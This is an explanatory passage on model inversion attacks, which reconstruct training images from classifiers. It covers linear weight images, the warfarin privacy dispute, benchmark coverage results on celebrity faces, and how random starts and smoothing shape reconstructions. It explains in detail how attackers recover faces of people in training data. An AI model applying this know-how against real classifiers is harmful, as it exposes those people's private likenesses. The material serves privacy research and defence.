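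The weight image of a real classifier therefore usually lies between the difference of the class averages and the maximum-margin picture. Where it lies depends on the training algorithm as well as the images. Soudry and colleagues found that Adam, a variant of gradient descent that rescales the step for each weight separately, did not approach the maximum-margin direction on data where plain gradient descent did. Because of this rescaling, Adam's weights are not a weighted sum of the training images.

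### When the weight image looks like neither class

In the example, the weight image points in the same direction as the class average because the two averages are exact opposites, so subtracting one from the other only doubles it. In general, the difference of the averages contains only what distinguishes the classes. Handwritten 3s and 7s both have ink along the top, for instance, and that ink largely cancels. The weights are negative where 7s have ink and 3s do not, so a reconstruction of a 3 shows a 7-shaped shadow that no handwritten 3 contains.

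An inversion can match the class average perfectly and still not resemble a training image. Tanay and Griffin built two classes of images. The left half of every image was random noise, and the right half was all black in one class and all white in the other. They trained a linear classifier on 5,000 images of each class, and its weights were near zero on the left and about equal on the right. Inverting the white class from a mid-grey start would return a plain grey left half and a bright right half. The class average looks like this too, because noise averages out to grey, but every training image had a noisy left half.

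The contrast can also differ greatly from the difference of averages, depending partly on regularisation, a penalty on the size of the weights during training (λ instead penalises pixels during the attack). Strong regularisation keeps the weights so small that every confidence stays near 0.5, so all images have nearly equal multipliers, as in the first training step. With balanced classes, the weight image is then close to the difference of averages. Tanay and Griffin confirmed this for 3s and 7s. With weak regularisation, the weights tilted towards patterns that hardly vary among the images, because large weights on such patterns can help separate the last few difficult cases.

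Tilting the weights can greatly change the weight image while barely changing the classifier's answers. Tanay and Griffin worked out a case in which the images have a million times less variance in one direction than in another. Increasing the tilt towards the low-variance direction from 9 to 81 degrees changes the answer for only 0.2% of images, but the two weight images, and so the reconstructions, are 72 degrees apart. An attacker who inverted the classifier at 81 degrees would get a picture dominated by a pattern barely present in the training images.

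A mismatch can also occur when the classes overlap and data are ample. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warned brain researchers against reading classifier weights as a map of where a signal is. Their argument also applies to pixels. In one of their examples, which has two measurements, the class averages are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0). The second measurement has the same average in both classes, but the best linear classifier has weights proportional to (1, 2).

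The classifier gives weight to the second measurement because it helps cancel the noise in the first. The noise in the two measurements is negatively correlated, with variances of 1.02 and 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30. Adding twice the second measurement to the first cuts the noise variance from 1.02 to 0.42 and leaves the difference between the classes unchanged. If these measurements were pixels, model inversion would return a picture whose second pixel was twice as bright as its first, although the class average is zero at the second pixel.

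Haufe and colleagues also proposed a remedy, multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the data. That matrix is computed over both classes together, so the gap between their averages raises the variance of the first measurement from 1.02 to 3.27 if the classes are equally common. The multiplication turns the weights (1, 2) into (2.67, 0), which correctly puts all the difference in the first measurement. An attacker can't get the covariance from the weights alone, but could estimate it from public images of the same kind. Uncorrected weights are proportional to the difference in averages only if the pixels are uncorrelated and equally variable. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are strongly correlated, so a weight image from a well-trained classifier rarely shows accurately how the averages differ.

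### More than two classes

A softmax classifier with many classes has one weight image per class, which Johnson (2019), in a computer vision lecture at the University of Michigan, calls the class's template. If wₖ is the weight image of class k and pₖ its confidence, then

gradient of log pₖ = wₖ − (p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + … )

As with cat, dog and ship, the search adds the target's template and subtracts those of the classes that the current image resembles.

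If the weights start at zero and the K classes are balanced, every confidence starts at 1/K, and one training step makes wₖ proportional to the average of class k minus the average of all the training images. For a face classifier, this is one person's average face minus everybody's average face. Features that all faces share, such as the position of the eyes, cancel, leaving the ways this person differs from the rest.

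An attacker can recover the person's average face exactly by adding the overall average face to a suitable multiple of wₖ, or approximately by using an estimate of the overall average from public photographs. Many training programs, like the one Simonyan and colleagues used, subtract the mean image from every photograph before training. The one-step reconstruction of a class is then the class average, up to its contrast. Longer training changes this in the same way as for two classes. Soudry and colleagues showed that, for almost all separable data, the weight images approach the smallest set for which every training image scores at least 1 higher for its own class than for any other.

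The single-solution argument also carries over. The logarithm of pₖ is the class's own logit minus the logarithm of the sum of all the exponentials. The logit changes at a constant rate along any straight line between images, and the subtracted logarithm never bends downwards, so log pₖ never bends upwards. Adding the penalty again leaves one best image:

x* = (wₖ − (p₁*w₁ + p₂*w₂ + … )) / λ

Unlike in the two-class case, λ now affects the direction of the solution as well as its size, because it changes the confidences that weight the sum. Take three classes and three pixels, with weight images (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) and no biases. The first two classes are lookalikes that differ only in the second pixel. A search for the first class gives these results:

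| λ | Reconstruction | Second pixel ÷ first pixel |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | (0.03, 0.06, −0.03) | 2.1 |
| 1 | (0.20, 0.50, −0.20) | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | (0.49, 1.82, −0.49) | 3.7 |

With a strong penalty, the image stays close to grey and the search subtracts all three weight images about equally. With a weak penalty, the classifier's confidence in the third class soon drops, and most of the remaining gain comes from raising the target's score relative to the lookalike's. The second pixel, the only one that differs between those two classes, grows disproportionately large. For a face classifier, the equivalent would be a caricature that exaggerates whatever distinguishes the target from the most similar other person.

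Every starting image still leads to this caricature, because the weight images stay fixed while the pixels change. In a network with hidden layers, the gradients of the logits change from image to image, and a single best image is no longer guaranteed.

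## A CIFAR-10 classifier, where each class holds many different objects

In the 2015 face attack, all the training images in a class showed the same person. Most classifiers have classes with more varied images. CIFAR-10, a standard test for object recognition, contains 60,000 small colour photographs, 6,000 for each of ten classes: airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. The dog class covers many breeds, poses and backgrounds.

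In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) ran the 2015 attack on a convolutional network trained on these photographs, to show how model inversion differs from membership inference. They printed one reconstruction for each class. None showed a recognisable object or corresponded to a particular training photograph. At best, they wrote, a few, such as the truck, vaguely resembled the average of all the images in the class.

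### Why an average face is a face and an average dog is not a dog

Each photograph can be treated as the class average plus a remainder unique to it. If the remainders are unrelated, averaging n photographs reduces what remains of them to about 1/√n of its original size. That is 38% for the seven photographs per person in the 2015 attack and 1.4% for the 5,000 photographs per class in the usual CIFAR-10 training set. An average over a CIFAR-10 class therefore shows almost only what the photographs have in common, pixel by pixel.

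Photographs of dogs have much less in common than photographs of one person's face, where the eyes, nose and hairline stay in roughly the same places. Images in the same class can even cancel out when averaged. For example, if 0 is mid-grey, a two-pixel image of a white car on a dark road might be (0.4, −0.4) and one of a dark car on snow (−0.4, 0.4), which average to plain grey.

Shokri and colleagues concluded from this that the attack finds an average of the features that characterise the class. People can recognise the average when the class is one person, but it means nothing to a viewer when the class is diverse. The researchers expected that inverting the warfarin model in this way would give an average of many patients' genomes, and that inverting a classifier of people's movements would give an average of many people's routes, neither of which would identify any individual.

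"Average" is a loose description here. Inverting even a linear classifier can produce an image quite unlike the class average, and no formula relates a convolutional network's reconstruction to that average. The claim that the reconstructions are averages is based on how they looked, and Shokri and colleagues did not report a measurement of how close each one was to its class average.

The experiment also used both more varied classes and a deeper network than the most successful 2015 attack. The 2015 attack had already produced blurry faces from networks with hidden layers, even though each class was a single person, so the search may have caused some of the failure on CIFAR-10. Running the same attack on a convolutional network trained on faces, or on a linear classifier trained on CIFAR-10, would have separated the effect of the classes from the effect of the network.

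A later experiment shows that a poor reconstruction is weak evidence about what a network contains. In *SoK*, a benchmark of ten reconstruction attacks, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) added a black 16-by-16-pixel square to the corner of some training photographs. Networks are known to memorise this kind of pattern strongly. Two of the attacks reproduced the square clearly, but another never did, even though the attacker's own example images included it.

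### The dispute over the warfarin model

Shokri and colleagues' second objection applies even when inversion works well. For a given model and record, inversion runs the same way whether or not the record was in the training data. The attacker therefore can't use it to find out who was in the data, and may learn just as much about people who were not.

Shokri and colleagues took this argument from Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, who had criticised the warfarin study in a 2016 blog post titled *Statistical Inference Considered Harmful*. The warfarin attack works because the gene affects the dose in everybody, which is a scientific fact about the population. Similarly, an employer can use a study linking smoking to cancer to infer something about every smoker who applies for a job, including those who never took part in the study. If this counts as a breach, then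 the study breached the privacy of people its researchers had never heard of, which Shokri and colleagues compared to "spooky action at a distance". A model's creator could prevent this only by publishing a model that had learned nothing.

The results mostly support McSherry. For the VKORC1 gene, the warfarin attack beat guessing by up to 22 percentage points on patients in the training data. Fredrikson and colleagues also ran it on 853 patients kept out of training, and it was about three points less accurate, so it kept roughly 19 of the 22 points. The often-repeated figure of 4% comes from the introduction to the warfarin study. The detailed results give a gap of three points in accuracy, and four points on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. For the other gene, CYP2C9, the gap was 1.5 points.

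The gap is small, but when Fredrikson and colleagues repeated the comparison on 100 different splits of the data, the attack did better on the training patients on average, by more than chance would explain. They took this as a leak of information specifically about those patients. Shokri and colleagues attributed the gap to overfitting, meaning that the model fitted its training data more closely than new data. They added that an attacker could not use the gap to identify the training patients, because measuring it requires already knowing who they are.

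Fredrikson and colleagues also tried differential privacy as a defence, which adds random noise so that changing any one person's record would barely change the result. With enough noise, the attack was no more accurate for training patients than for others, and it was only about five points better than guessing for everyone. But in simulated clinical trials, the noisy models raised the risk of death and other bad outcomes to as much as 1.26 times the risk under the standard fixed starting dose. McSherry's argument implies this result, because the doctor and the attacker rely on the same link between gene and dose, so noise that hides it from the attacker also hides it from the doctor.

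Two of the warfarin researchers, Matt Fredrikson and Somesh Jha, later adopted a stricter measure. With Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, they defined the attacker's advantage as

advantage = accuracy on people in the training data − accuracy on the general population

They wrote that the older comparison, with an attacker who has no model, does not isolate the risk to the people whose data trained the model. By the new measure, the warfarin attack's advantage drops from 22 points to about three.

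Yeom and colleagues found that this advantage depends on both overfitting and influence, which is how much the missing attribute changes the model's output. If the attribute has no influence, the output contains no information about it. If it has a very large influence, the attacker can work it out for anyone, in the training data or not, so the advantage vanishes. The advantage against people in the training data is largest when influence is between these extremes.

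The dispute resurfaced in 2021 over the US Census Bureau's plan to add noise to its published figures. After a working paper criticised the plan, a group of experts on differential privacy and cryptography accused the paper of "a common but serious mistake" in their reply, *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*.

### When the class is a person

McSherry's objection does not apply to face classifiers, because a classifier can learn a person's face only from that person's data. If one of the warfarin patients had refused to take part, the model would have been almost the same, and an attacker who knew that patient's dose could have guessed the gene nearly as well. Removing one truck from CIFAR-10 would make no visible difference to the truck reconstruction either. But if one of the 40 people in the 2015 experiment had withheld their seven photographs, the classifier would have had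 no class for that person, so an attacker would have had nothing to invert.

When each class is one person, the reconstructed face is personal information about someone in the training data. Shokri and colleagues accepted that people can recognise the average face, but they called face recognition the only such scenario. The same should hold for any classifier with one class per person, such as one that recognises voices or signatures.

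The measure that Yeom and colleagues proposed gives different results here depending on whether the members of the training data are photographs or people. In the 2015 recognition test, workers matched the reconstructions to photographs that the researchers had held back from training. If the members are photographs, the workers' success shows no leak, because the photographs they matched were all non-members. If the members are people, everyone in the test was a member, and a stranger's face could not have been recovered.

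Differential privacy has the same ambiguity. Even if the noise hides whether any one photograph was in the training set, the classifier can still learn the person's face from the other six. Protecting the face would take more noise, enough to hide the combined contribution of all seven photographs.

Visual similarity can also make an attack look more successful than it was. Shokri and colleagues discussed an attack by other researchers on a classifier that stores a few training examples among its weights. Those researchers extracted handwritten digits and judged them by their resemblance to the stored ones. But handwritten 1s look much alike, so an extracted 1 will resemble every 1 in the class, including those that were never in the training set. A reconstruction is evidence about a particular training image only if it resembles that image more than it resembles others of the same class.

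### Counting the training images that reconstructions match

Wen and colleagues built a measure around this problem. The attack has to return as many reconstructions as there are training images. For each reconstruction, they find the most similar training image of the same class. Then

coverage = (training images that are the nearest match to at least one reconstruction) / (all training images)

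If a class has four training images and all four reconstructions are closest to the same training image, coverage is 25%. An attack that returned every training image exactly would have 100% coverage.

They trained classifiers on between 1,000 and 20,000 photographs of 1,000 celebrities from the public CelebA dataset, with the same number of photographs for each celebrity. The smallest set has one photograph per person, so a reconstruction of that person can match only that photograph. Coverage is therefore 100% however bad the reconstruction is, and the drop from 100% to the next figure means little.

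For comparison, if all of a person's reconstructions were identical, they would all match the same photograph, and coverage with n photographs per person would be 1/n. If each reconstruction instead matched one of the person's photographs at random, the expected coverage would be 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ.

| Training images | Per person | All reconstructions identical | Random matching | MI-Face | DeepInversion | Revealer | PLGMI |
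|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 2 | 50% | 75% | 54% | 56% | 61% | 56% |
| 5,000 | 5 | 20% | 67% | 31% | 32% | 44% | 32% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 10% | 65% | 18% | 21% | 37% | 21% |
| 15,000 | 15 | 7% | 64% | 14% | 19% | 34% | 16% |
| 20,000 | 20 | 5% | 64% | 10% | 16% | 32% | 14% |

The last four columns are from Wen and colleagues, who measured similarity here by the average squared difference between pixels. They started MI-Face, the 2015 attack, from random images because the original all-zero start would have given only one picture per person. DeepInversion guides the search with statistics about the training images, which many networks store in their layers. Revealer (the attack from *The Secret Revealer*) and PLGMI both search through a generator.

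Even random matching drops to 64% coverage, which explains some of the fall, but the attacks' coverage falls much further. With 20 photographs per person, the 20 MI-Face reconstructions matched about two different photographs in total, while PLGMI matched fewer than three and Revealer about six. Twenty varied pictures of a person should match more of the photographs, so the reconstructions of each person were probably much more alike than the person's real photographs. Wen and colleagues concluded that current attacks tend to capture general information about the training data and not the details of individual images.

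Coverage depends heavily on the similarity measure. With SSIM, which compares local patterns of brightness and contrast and equals 1 for identical images, MI-Face's coverage at 20 photographs per person was 55% instead of 10%. But the average SSIM was only 0.023, so the reconstructions had almost no structure in common with any photograph and the choice of nearest match was close to random. The higher coverage doesn't show a better attack, because random matching gives 64%.

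MI-Face's low coverage by squared difference also doesn't show that it recovered an average face. Its images had an average squared difference of 0.126 from the nearest photograph, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. A plain grey rectangle would score about 0.083 if the photograph's pixel values were spread evenly over that range. PLGMI, whose images looked like faces, scored 0.074. Wen and colleagues also showed MI-Face images that looked like noise, even though a second classifier assigned them to the intended class with over 90% confidence.

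### One photograph per person

When a class has only one photograph, recovering the class means recovering that photograph. To test how well the attacks did this, Wen and colleagues chose 1,000 photographs that were in all six training sets. For each one, they took the closest reconstruction from each of the six classifiers and asked OpenAI's GPT-4o which looked most like the original. With Revealer, GPT-4o chose the reconstruction from the classifier trained on one photograph per person 349 times and the one from the classifier trained on 20 per person 54 times. An even split among the six classifiers would have been about 167 each. The counts for PLGMI were similar, at 325 and 68.

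This fits what they call memorisation, which is how much more likely a classifier is to label an image correctly if it trained on that image than if it didn't. They estimated it at 1.000 for the smallest training set, where each person had only one photograph and leaving it out removed that person's class. At 20 photographs per person it was 0.301, since the classifier could usually learn the face from the other 19.

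But more photographs per person did not always make the match worse. With the Swin Transformer, a newer classifier design, one photograph per person won only 101 of the 1,000 comparisons, while two per person won 435 and 20 per person won 4. Wen and colleagues attribute this to such networks needing more data to train well. An attack can't recover features that the classifier has not learned, so the match can be poor when the training set is too small as well as when it is too large.

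### Faces early in training, individual images later

Mazzone, Everts and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Privacy Attacks in the Gray-Box Setting to Enhance Collaborative Learning Schemes*, looked at the same question during training. They rebuilt the 2015 network with 3,000 hidden units, trained it on the same AT&T faces, and ran the 2015 attack on copies saved at different epochs (passes through the training data). The reconstructed face looked more like the person's photographs as training went on, but it was already good after a few epochs. They explained that the attack works as soon as the classifier generalises well enough to recognise the person in new photographs. This is modest evidence, because they judged the likeness by eye and showed a single face.

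Membership inference started working later in training. On a small network trained to read handwritten digits, the attack's accuracy stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing until about epoch 90. By the end of training, it was about 64% when the attack used the network's last layer. The two experiments used different networks and images, so their timings can't be compared exactly, but the order makes sense. A network first learns what the images of a class have in common, and responds differently to its training images than to new ones only later, once it starts to overfit.

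The two kinds of leak may therefore need different defences. Shokri and colleagues tested regularisation in a classifier that sorted shoppers into 100 groups by their purchases. Moderate regularisation cut the accuracy of their membership inference attack from 92% to 77% and raised the classifier's accuracy on new shoppers from 66% to 72%. But the result of Mazzone and colleagues suggests that privacy and accuracy could conflict for model inversion on a face classifier, because a classifier that recognises a person better in new photographs may also give a better portrait.

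## Deep networks inverted from different random starts

On a linear classifier, a penalty on pixel values gives the search a single best image, so every random start ends at the same picture. With hidden layers, different starts may end at different pictures. Most of the evidence on this comes from researchers studying what networks have learned, rather than attacking them. They run the same search on any unit in a network, either a class's logit or a hidden unit, and call it activation maximisation. They and the researchers who study attacks describe the effect of the random start in ways that seem to conflict.

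### A two-pixel network with two best images

The car example from the CIFAR-10 discussion shows how the one-solution argument fails. One car image is white on a dark road, (0.4, −0.4), another is dark on snow, (−0.4, 0.4), and their average is plain grey. A linear logit that rises towards one of these images falls towards the other. Two hidden units are enough to score both highly:

logit = max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂ − x₁)

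The first unit responds when the first pixel is brighter, and the second unit responds when the second pixel is brighter. (The function max(0, z), known as ReLU, is the usual non-linear step in modern networks.) Suppose the attacker maximises this logit minus (λ/2)‖x‖², with λ = 2.5. While the first pixel is brighter, the gradient is (1, −1) − 2.5x, which is zero at (0.4, −0.4). While the second is brighter, it is zero at (−0.4, 0.4). With a step size of 0.2, three starts end in three places:

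| Start | After one step | After ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.4) | (0.45, 0.00) | (0.40, −0.40) |
| (0.1, 0.2) | (−0.15, 0.30) | (−0.40, 0.40) |
| (0.3, 0.3) | (0.15, 0.15) | (0.00, 0.00) |

Both car images have a penalised score of 0.4. The image halfway between them is plain grey and scores 0, whereas in the linear proof the image halfway between two equally good images had to score higher than either. The third start ends at the grey image because its two pixels are equal. Both hidden units therefore output 0, and standard software treats the slope of ReLU at 0 as 0, so only the penalty changes the image.

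A real network has thousands of hidden units. Each ReLU unit is active for some images and inactive for others, and each combination of active units gives the network a different set of effective weights. The gradient therefore changes as the search moves, and the score can have many separate peaks.

Even without separate peaks, a search on the confidence may not move far from its starting image. The slope of the confidence with respect to its logit falls from 0.25 at a confidence of 0.5 to about 0.01 at 0.99. Once the search reaches a high-confidence image, it has almost no slope to follow, so it stops near the first such image.

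### Noise that scores like a photograph

That image is often unrecognisable to a person. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019), a survey of activation maximisation, shows an example from CaffeNet, a convolutional network trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet photographs. A search for "bell pepper" that started from random noise and used no image prior produced an image that the network labelled a bell pepper but that still looks like noise to a person.

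Noise is an efficient way to raise a class's logit because the search can adjust every pixel separately. Suppose the logit has a slope of 0.1 or −0.1 with respect to each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image. Moving every number by 0.01 in the direction that raises the logit increases it by about 3, which multiplies the odds of the class by about 20. Moving every number by the same amount in a random direction would typically change the logit by about 0.06. The pattern that raises the logit looks like grain too faint for a person to notice.

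A search may exploit the quirks of one network, so many papers on model inversion report attack accuracy, the share of reconstructions that a second, separately trained classifier assigns to the targeted class. But when Wen and colleagues used the 2015 attack, it produced noise that the second classifier still assigned to the targeted class with confidence above 0.9. Both classifiers had learned from the same kind of images, so the second probably relied on some of the same fragile patterns as the first. High attack accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a person would recognise anything in the reconstructions.

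In *Network Inversion and Its Applications*, Suhail, Tang and Sethi (2024) trained an image-producing network to find inputs that a classifier would label as a given class, and rewarded it for making those inputs differ from one another. They did this for classifiers of handwritten digits, clothing, house numbers and CIFAR-10 images. More than 95% of the generated images received the intended label, and the images within a class were varied, but they were unlike anything in the training data. Evidently, a deep network can give many different images a high score for the same class, and most of them are not pictures of that class.

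This problem persists in newer work. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that a plain search for images matching a concept inside a network often produces fine-grained artefacts like those in adversarial examples. Its remedy is to randomly shift and distort the image after each search step, so that only patterns that survive this keep getting stronger.

Penalties do not always remove the noise. In the master's thesis *Exploratory Analysis of Enforcing Class-Specific Features in Image Reconstruction*, Żuromski (2025) trained the same small network on handwritten digits twice, once with plain gradient descent on batches of images and once with Adam. Both versions reached about 92% accuracy. With penalties on the size of pixel values and on differences between neighbouring pixels, the search turned noise into readable digits on the first version, except for the 4 and the 9, but produced none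 on the Adam version. Changing the search algorithm made no difference, so the cause lay in the trained weights. Adding adversarial examples to the training made the Adam version's digits legible. Żuromski judged the pictures by eye and tested only one small network, but two classifiers with the same accuracy can give very different reconstructions.

### Do different starts give the same picture?

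According to the 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues, searches from different random images "often converge to similar results". Wen and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the quality of the 2015 attack's reconstructions "highly depends on the initialization", because the search settles on an image near its start that the classifier labels confidently. The two claims do not directly contradict each other, since one is about similarity and the other about quality, but a search that stays near its start should produce different images from different starts.

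The survey's claim goes back to *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009), in which Erhan, Bengio and colleagues studied two kinds of network trained on distorted handwritten digits and small patches of natural photographs. One was the stacked denoising autoencoder, the design that gave the blurriest faces in 2015. For each hidden unit they ran the search from nine random images, and to their surprise most of the nine ended at roughly the same pattern, with similar final activations. They wrote that either they had been consistently lucky or the units' responses tended to have one dominant peak.

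Their result may not carry over to model inversion. Erhan and colleagues searched for images that excite hidden units rather than classes, and the networks they used for digits were trained without labels. They also compared the patterns by eye. After every step they rescaled the image to the average norm of a training image, which works like a penalty on the norm. Each step adds to the pattern that excites the unit, and the rescaling then shrinks the whole image, including what remains of the random start.

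The survey's other source for the claim gives mixed evidence. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) started their searches on CaffeNet from blurred averages of similar photographs instead of noise. Some hidden units in the sixth and seventh of the network's eight layers gave nearly the same picture from any start. One of them gave something like a yellow dog whether the search started from photocopiers or from trucks. For units in the last layer, which correspond to classes and are the ones model inversion targets, the search usually stayed close to its starting image, so different starts gave different pictures.

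No published study appears to have measured how alike the reconstructions of one class are across random starts. Several come close:

- Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, searched for images that give the same internal activations as a chosen photograph. They used 24 random starts for each of 24 photographs. Except with the strongest smoothing, the final errors barely differed between starts, with a standard deviation of about 0.02 or less. The pictures still differed, and more so in deeper layers. A wading bird's legs changed position in one layer, and in a later layer several copies of the bird appeared at different places and sizes.
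- *Gradient-free activation maximization for identifying effective stimuli* (2019) compared ten random starts for a search through a generator. The final activations varied by less than 10%, but this is again a measure of the score and not of the picture.
- *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) ran six searches from one and the same noise image, with identical settings, for each class. The six pictures were similar but not identical, so some of the variation between runs has nothing to do with the start.

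*Are Large-scale Soft Labels Necessary for Large-scale Dataset Distillation?* (2024) compares two synthetic images of the same class by the angle between their feature vectors, the numbers that a trained network computes from each image. Applying the same measure to reconstructions from, say, a hundred random starts would do much to settle the disagreement.

Even if every run recovered the same picture, the classifier might also score many other pictures highly. *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (Cadena, Weis and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated this with a model of a brain cell that responds to stripes. The model cell's response stayed above 80% of its maximum wherever the stripes fell, yet four of six searches ended with the stripes in the same place, because the response there was slightly higher. Cadena and colleagues then searched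 for whole batches of images at once, adding a reward for the distance between the two most similar images in the batch. For units in a middle layer of a convolutional network, the reward made that distance 2 to 100 times larger, while the average activation stayed above 90% of what the ordinary search reached.

### What pulls the runs together

Several features of a search make its results look alike, and researchers differ in which of them they use.

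Penalties and blurring erase traces of the starting image. In the linear case, a penalty on large pixel values shrank the part of the starting image that has no effect on the score, and it does the same within any region where a deep network behaves linearly. Blurring removes fine grain faster. If each step blurs the image and keeps 90% of the finest grain, less than 0.003% of the starting image's finest grain is left after 100 steps. The starting image then affects the result only by determining which peak the search climbs.

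Starting from faint noise has a similar effect, because the search's changes soon outweigh the noise. Elbaz, Yehudai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Reconstruction of Training Data from Group Invariant Networks*, drew the starting pixels from a normal distribution with variance 1/d, where d is the number of pixels. For 28-by-28 digits, the standard deviation is about 0.036, which is barely visible if black is 0 and white is 1. The 2015 attack started with every pixel at zero, so it had no starting noise at all.

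Different random starts produce more varied images for units in deeper layers. Erhan and colleagues point out that the image of a given norm that most activates a first-layer unit is the unit's weights, rescaled. Nguyen and colleagues saw no clearly different images for units in the first two layers of CaffeNet. From the third layer on, the images for one unit differed in rotation, pose and colour, and in deeper layers they also differed in the number and kind of objects.

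These differences could explain why the survey and the benchmark disagree. An attack that uses no prior, targets a class of a deep network and starts from strong noise should give a different image each time. A smoothed search on a hidden unit of a shallow network should often give the same image. Nobody seems to have varied these conditions one at a time, so how much each contributes is unknown.

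### How smoothing makes a picture look like an average

The usual smoothness penalty, known as total variation, adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of eleven pixels that rises evenly from −0.1 to 0.1 has ten differences of 0.02, for a total penalty of 0.004. A row of the same length that alternates between −0.1 and 0.1 has ten differences of 0.2, for a total of 0.4. The grainy row's penalty is a hundred times higher, although both rows cover the same range of brightness.

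The penalty removes eyelashes and fur along with the grain that fools the classifier, because it does not distinguish between them. A class average also lacks eyelashes and fur, but because these details fall in different places in different photographs. A smoothed reconstruction can therefore resemble a class average even if no images were averaged.

In the two-pixel network, adding a penalty of 1.875 × (x₁ − x₂)² moves the two best images from (0.4, −0.4) and (−0.4, 0.4) to (0.1, −0.1) and (−0.1, 0.1). Both are now close to plain grey, the class average, so an observer might not notice that there are still two of them.

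Mahendran and Vedaldi found the same trade-off in real networks, where smoothing made reconstructions easier to recognise but removed detail. Penalising the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels left isolated spikes in the image, while penalising their squares removed the spikes but made the image blurrier. They showed 13 people unfamiliar with the research pairs of images made with different amounts of smoothing and asked which was easier to understand. For every layer tested, people preferred at least some smoothing to none, and for very deep layers they strongly preferred a lot of it.

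The benchmark by Wen and colleagues tests these penalties on faces. One of its ten attacks, DeepDream, adds penalties on the size of pixel values and on total variation to the 2015 attack. The table compares the two attacks on coverage, which is the share of training photographs that the reconstructions match, and on the average squared difference from the nearest photograph.

| Photographs per person | Coverage if all reconstructions were identical | Coverage, 2015 attack | Coverage, with penalties | Squared difference, 2015 attack | Squared difference, with penalties |
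|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 54% | 54% | 0.145 | 0.100 |
| 5 | 20% | 31% | 27% | 0.132 | 0.069 |
| 10 | 10% | 18% | 14% | 0.131 | 0.053 |
| 20 | 5% | 10% | 8% | 0.126 | 0.041 |

With the penalties, 20 reconstructions of a person matched only about 1.5 different photographs on average, close to the single photograph that 20 identical pictures would match. This is consistent with the penalties making different runs produce similar images, though two different blurry pictures can also share a nearest photograph.

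The squared difference of 0.041 is lower than for attacks that search through a generator, even though those attacks produce images that look like real faces. This measure favours averages. If a pixel's brightness varies across a person's photographs with variance v, the average differs from a photograph by v in mean square, while two photographs differ from each other by 2v. Another standard measure uses a separate network's features to compare whole sets of images. By that measure, the penalised reconstructions were closer to the training photographs than the unpenalised ones at up to ten photographs per person, but further from them at 15 and 20. At every number of photographs per person, they scored roughly three to four times worse than the reconstructions of Revealer, which searches through a generator. The penalised reconstructions were smooth, with roughly the right brightness in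 the right places, but not realistic, as one would expect of images close to an average. Wen and colleagues did not compare them with the class averages.

### One picture for several kinds of bell pepper

Like a class average, a reconstruction can mix appearances that never occur together. As *Feature Visualization* (2017) points out, a classifier that recognises dogs has to respond both to close-ups of faces and to whole dogs seen from the side. In their multifaceted experiments, Nguyen and colleagues tested what happens when the search has to show such a class in one picture. They suspected that different areas would drift towards different appearances, such as a red pepper in one corner and a green one in another.

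To separate the appearances, they took the roughly 1,300 training photographs of a class and recorded the network's 4,096 seventh-layer outputs for each. They compressed these outputs to two numbers per photograph and grouped the photographs into ten clusters. For each cluster, they averaged the 15 photographs nearest the centre and started a search from that blurred average. The search used a smoothness penalty and small random shifts of the image.

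The ten searches for "bell pepper" produced images that included a single red pepper on white, several red peppers, yellow peppers, and green peppers on the plant. Those for "movie theater" produced rows of seats inside and a lit façade at night. The colours were more natural and the objects more coherent than in earlier work. The classifier had therefore retained information about several appearances of each class, which a single image can't fully show.

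Nguyen and colleagues blended two photographs from different clusters of the same class in varying proportions and started a search from each blend. The search usually ended with one type of image or the other, not a mixture. Blends of an ostrich close-up and distant ostriches on grass produced either large heads against the sky or birds on a plain. Some types disappeared even when the search started from them. A search that began from a cut-open or stuffed pepper ended with a whole one, perhaps because whole peppers are far more common in the training photographs.

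Unlike a linear classifier's weights, a search in a deep network does not blend a class's different appearances pixel by pixel. When a recovered image does mix them, the more likely cause is that separate parts of it settled on separate peaks. Heavy smoothing reduces this patchwork. In preliminary tests, it produced one blurry object in the middle of the image instead of many sharp fragments, which is closer to what people mean when they say a reconstruction looks like a class average.

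An attacker would not have the training photographs that supplied these starting images. Nguyen and colleagues note that any natural images would do, since the attacker can use the network to find ones that activate the class. But the starting image then supplies some of the colour and layout, and the attacker can't tell how much of the result came from the classifier.

### Mirror images and rotated copies

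Averaging can also arise from symmetry. Many classifiers give nearly the same scores to a photograph and its mirror image, and engineers can build networks that give them exactly the same scores. In such a network, the gradient at a mirrored image is the mirror image of the original gradient. If the starting image is its own mirror image, it therefore stays symmetric at every step.

The two-pixel network has this property because swapping the pixels doesn't change the logit. The start (0.3, 0.3) is its own mirror image, and it ended at plain grey, which is the average of (0.4, −0.4) and its mirrored copy.

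Elbaz and colleagues proved the general version for any finite set of flips and rotations, and tested it on networks that sorted images into two classes, such as the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10. The networks gave identical scores to flipped copies of an image, or to all eight flipped and rotated versions. Reconstructions often ended up near the average of all the versions of a training image. For a handwritten 3 and its mirror image, that average looks something like an 8. For a face seen from the front, the average would still be a face, but more symmetrical than the real one.

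The proof does not fully explain the result. It shows that a search never loses a symmetry it already has, but Elbaz and colleagues started from random noise, which has no symmetry. In the two-pixel network, any start with unequal pixels ends at one of the two car images, not at their average. Elbaz and colleagues wrote that the reason for the failure is still unclear. Their networks were trained on 50 or 100 images and were much smaller than a working face classifier.

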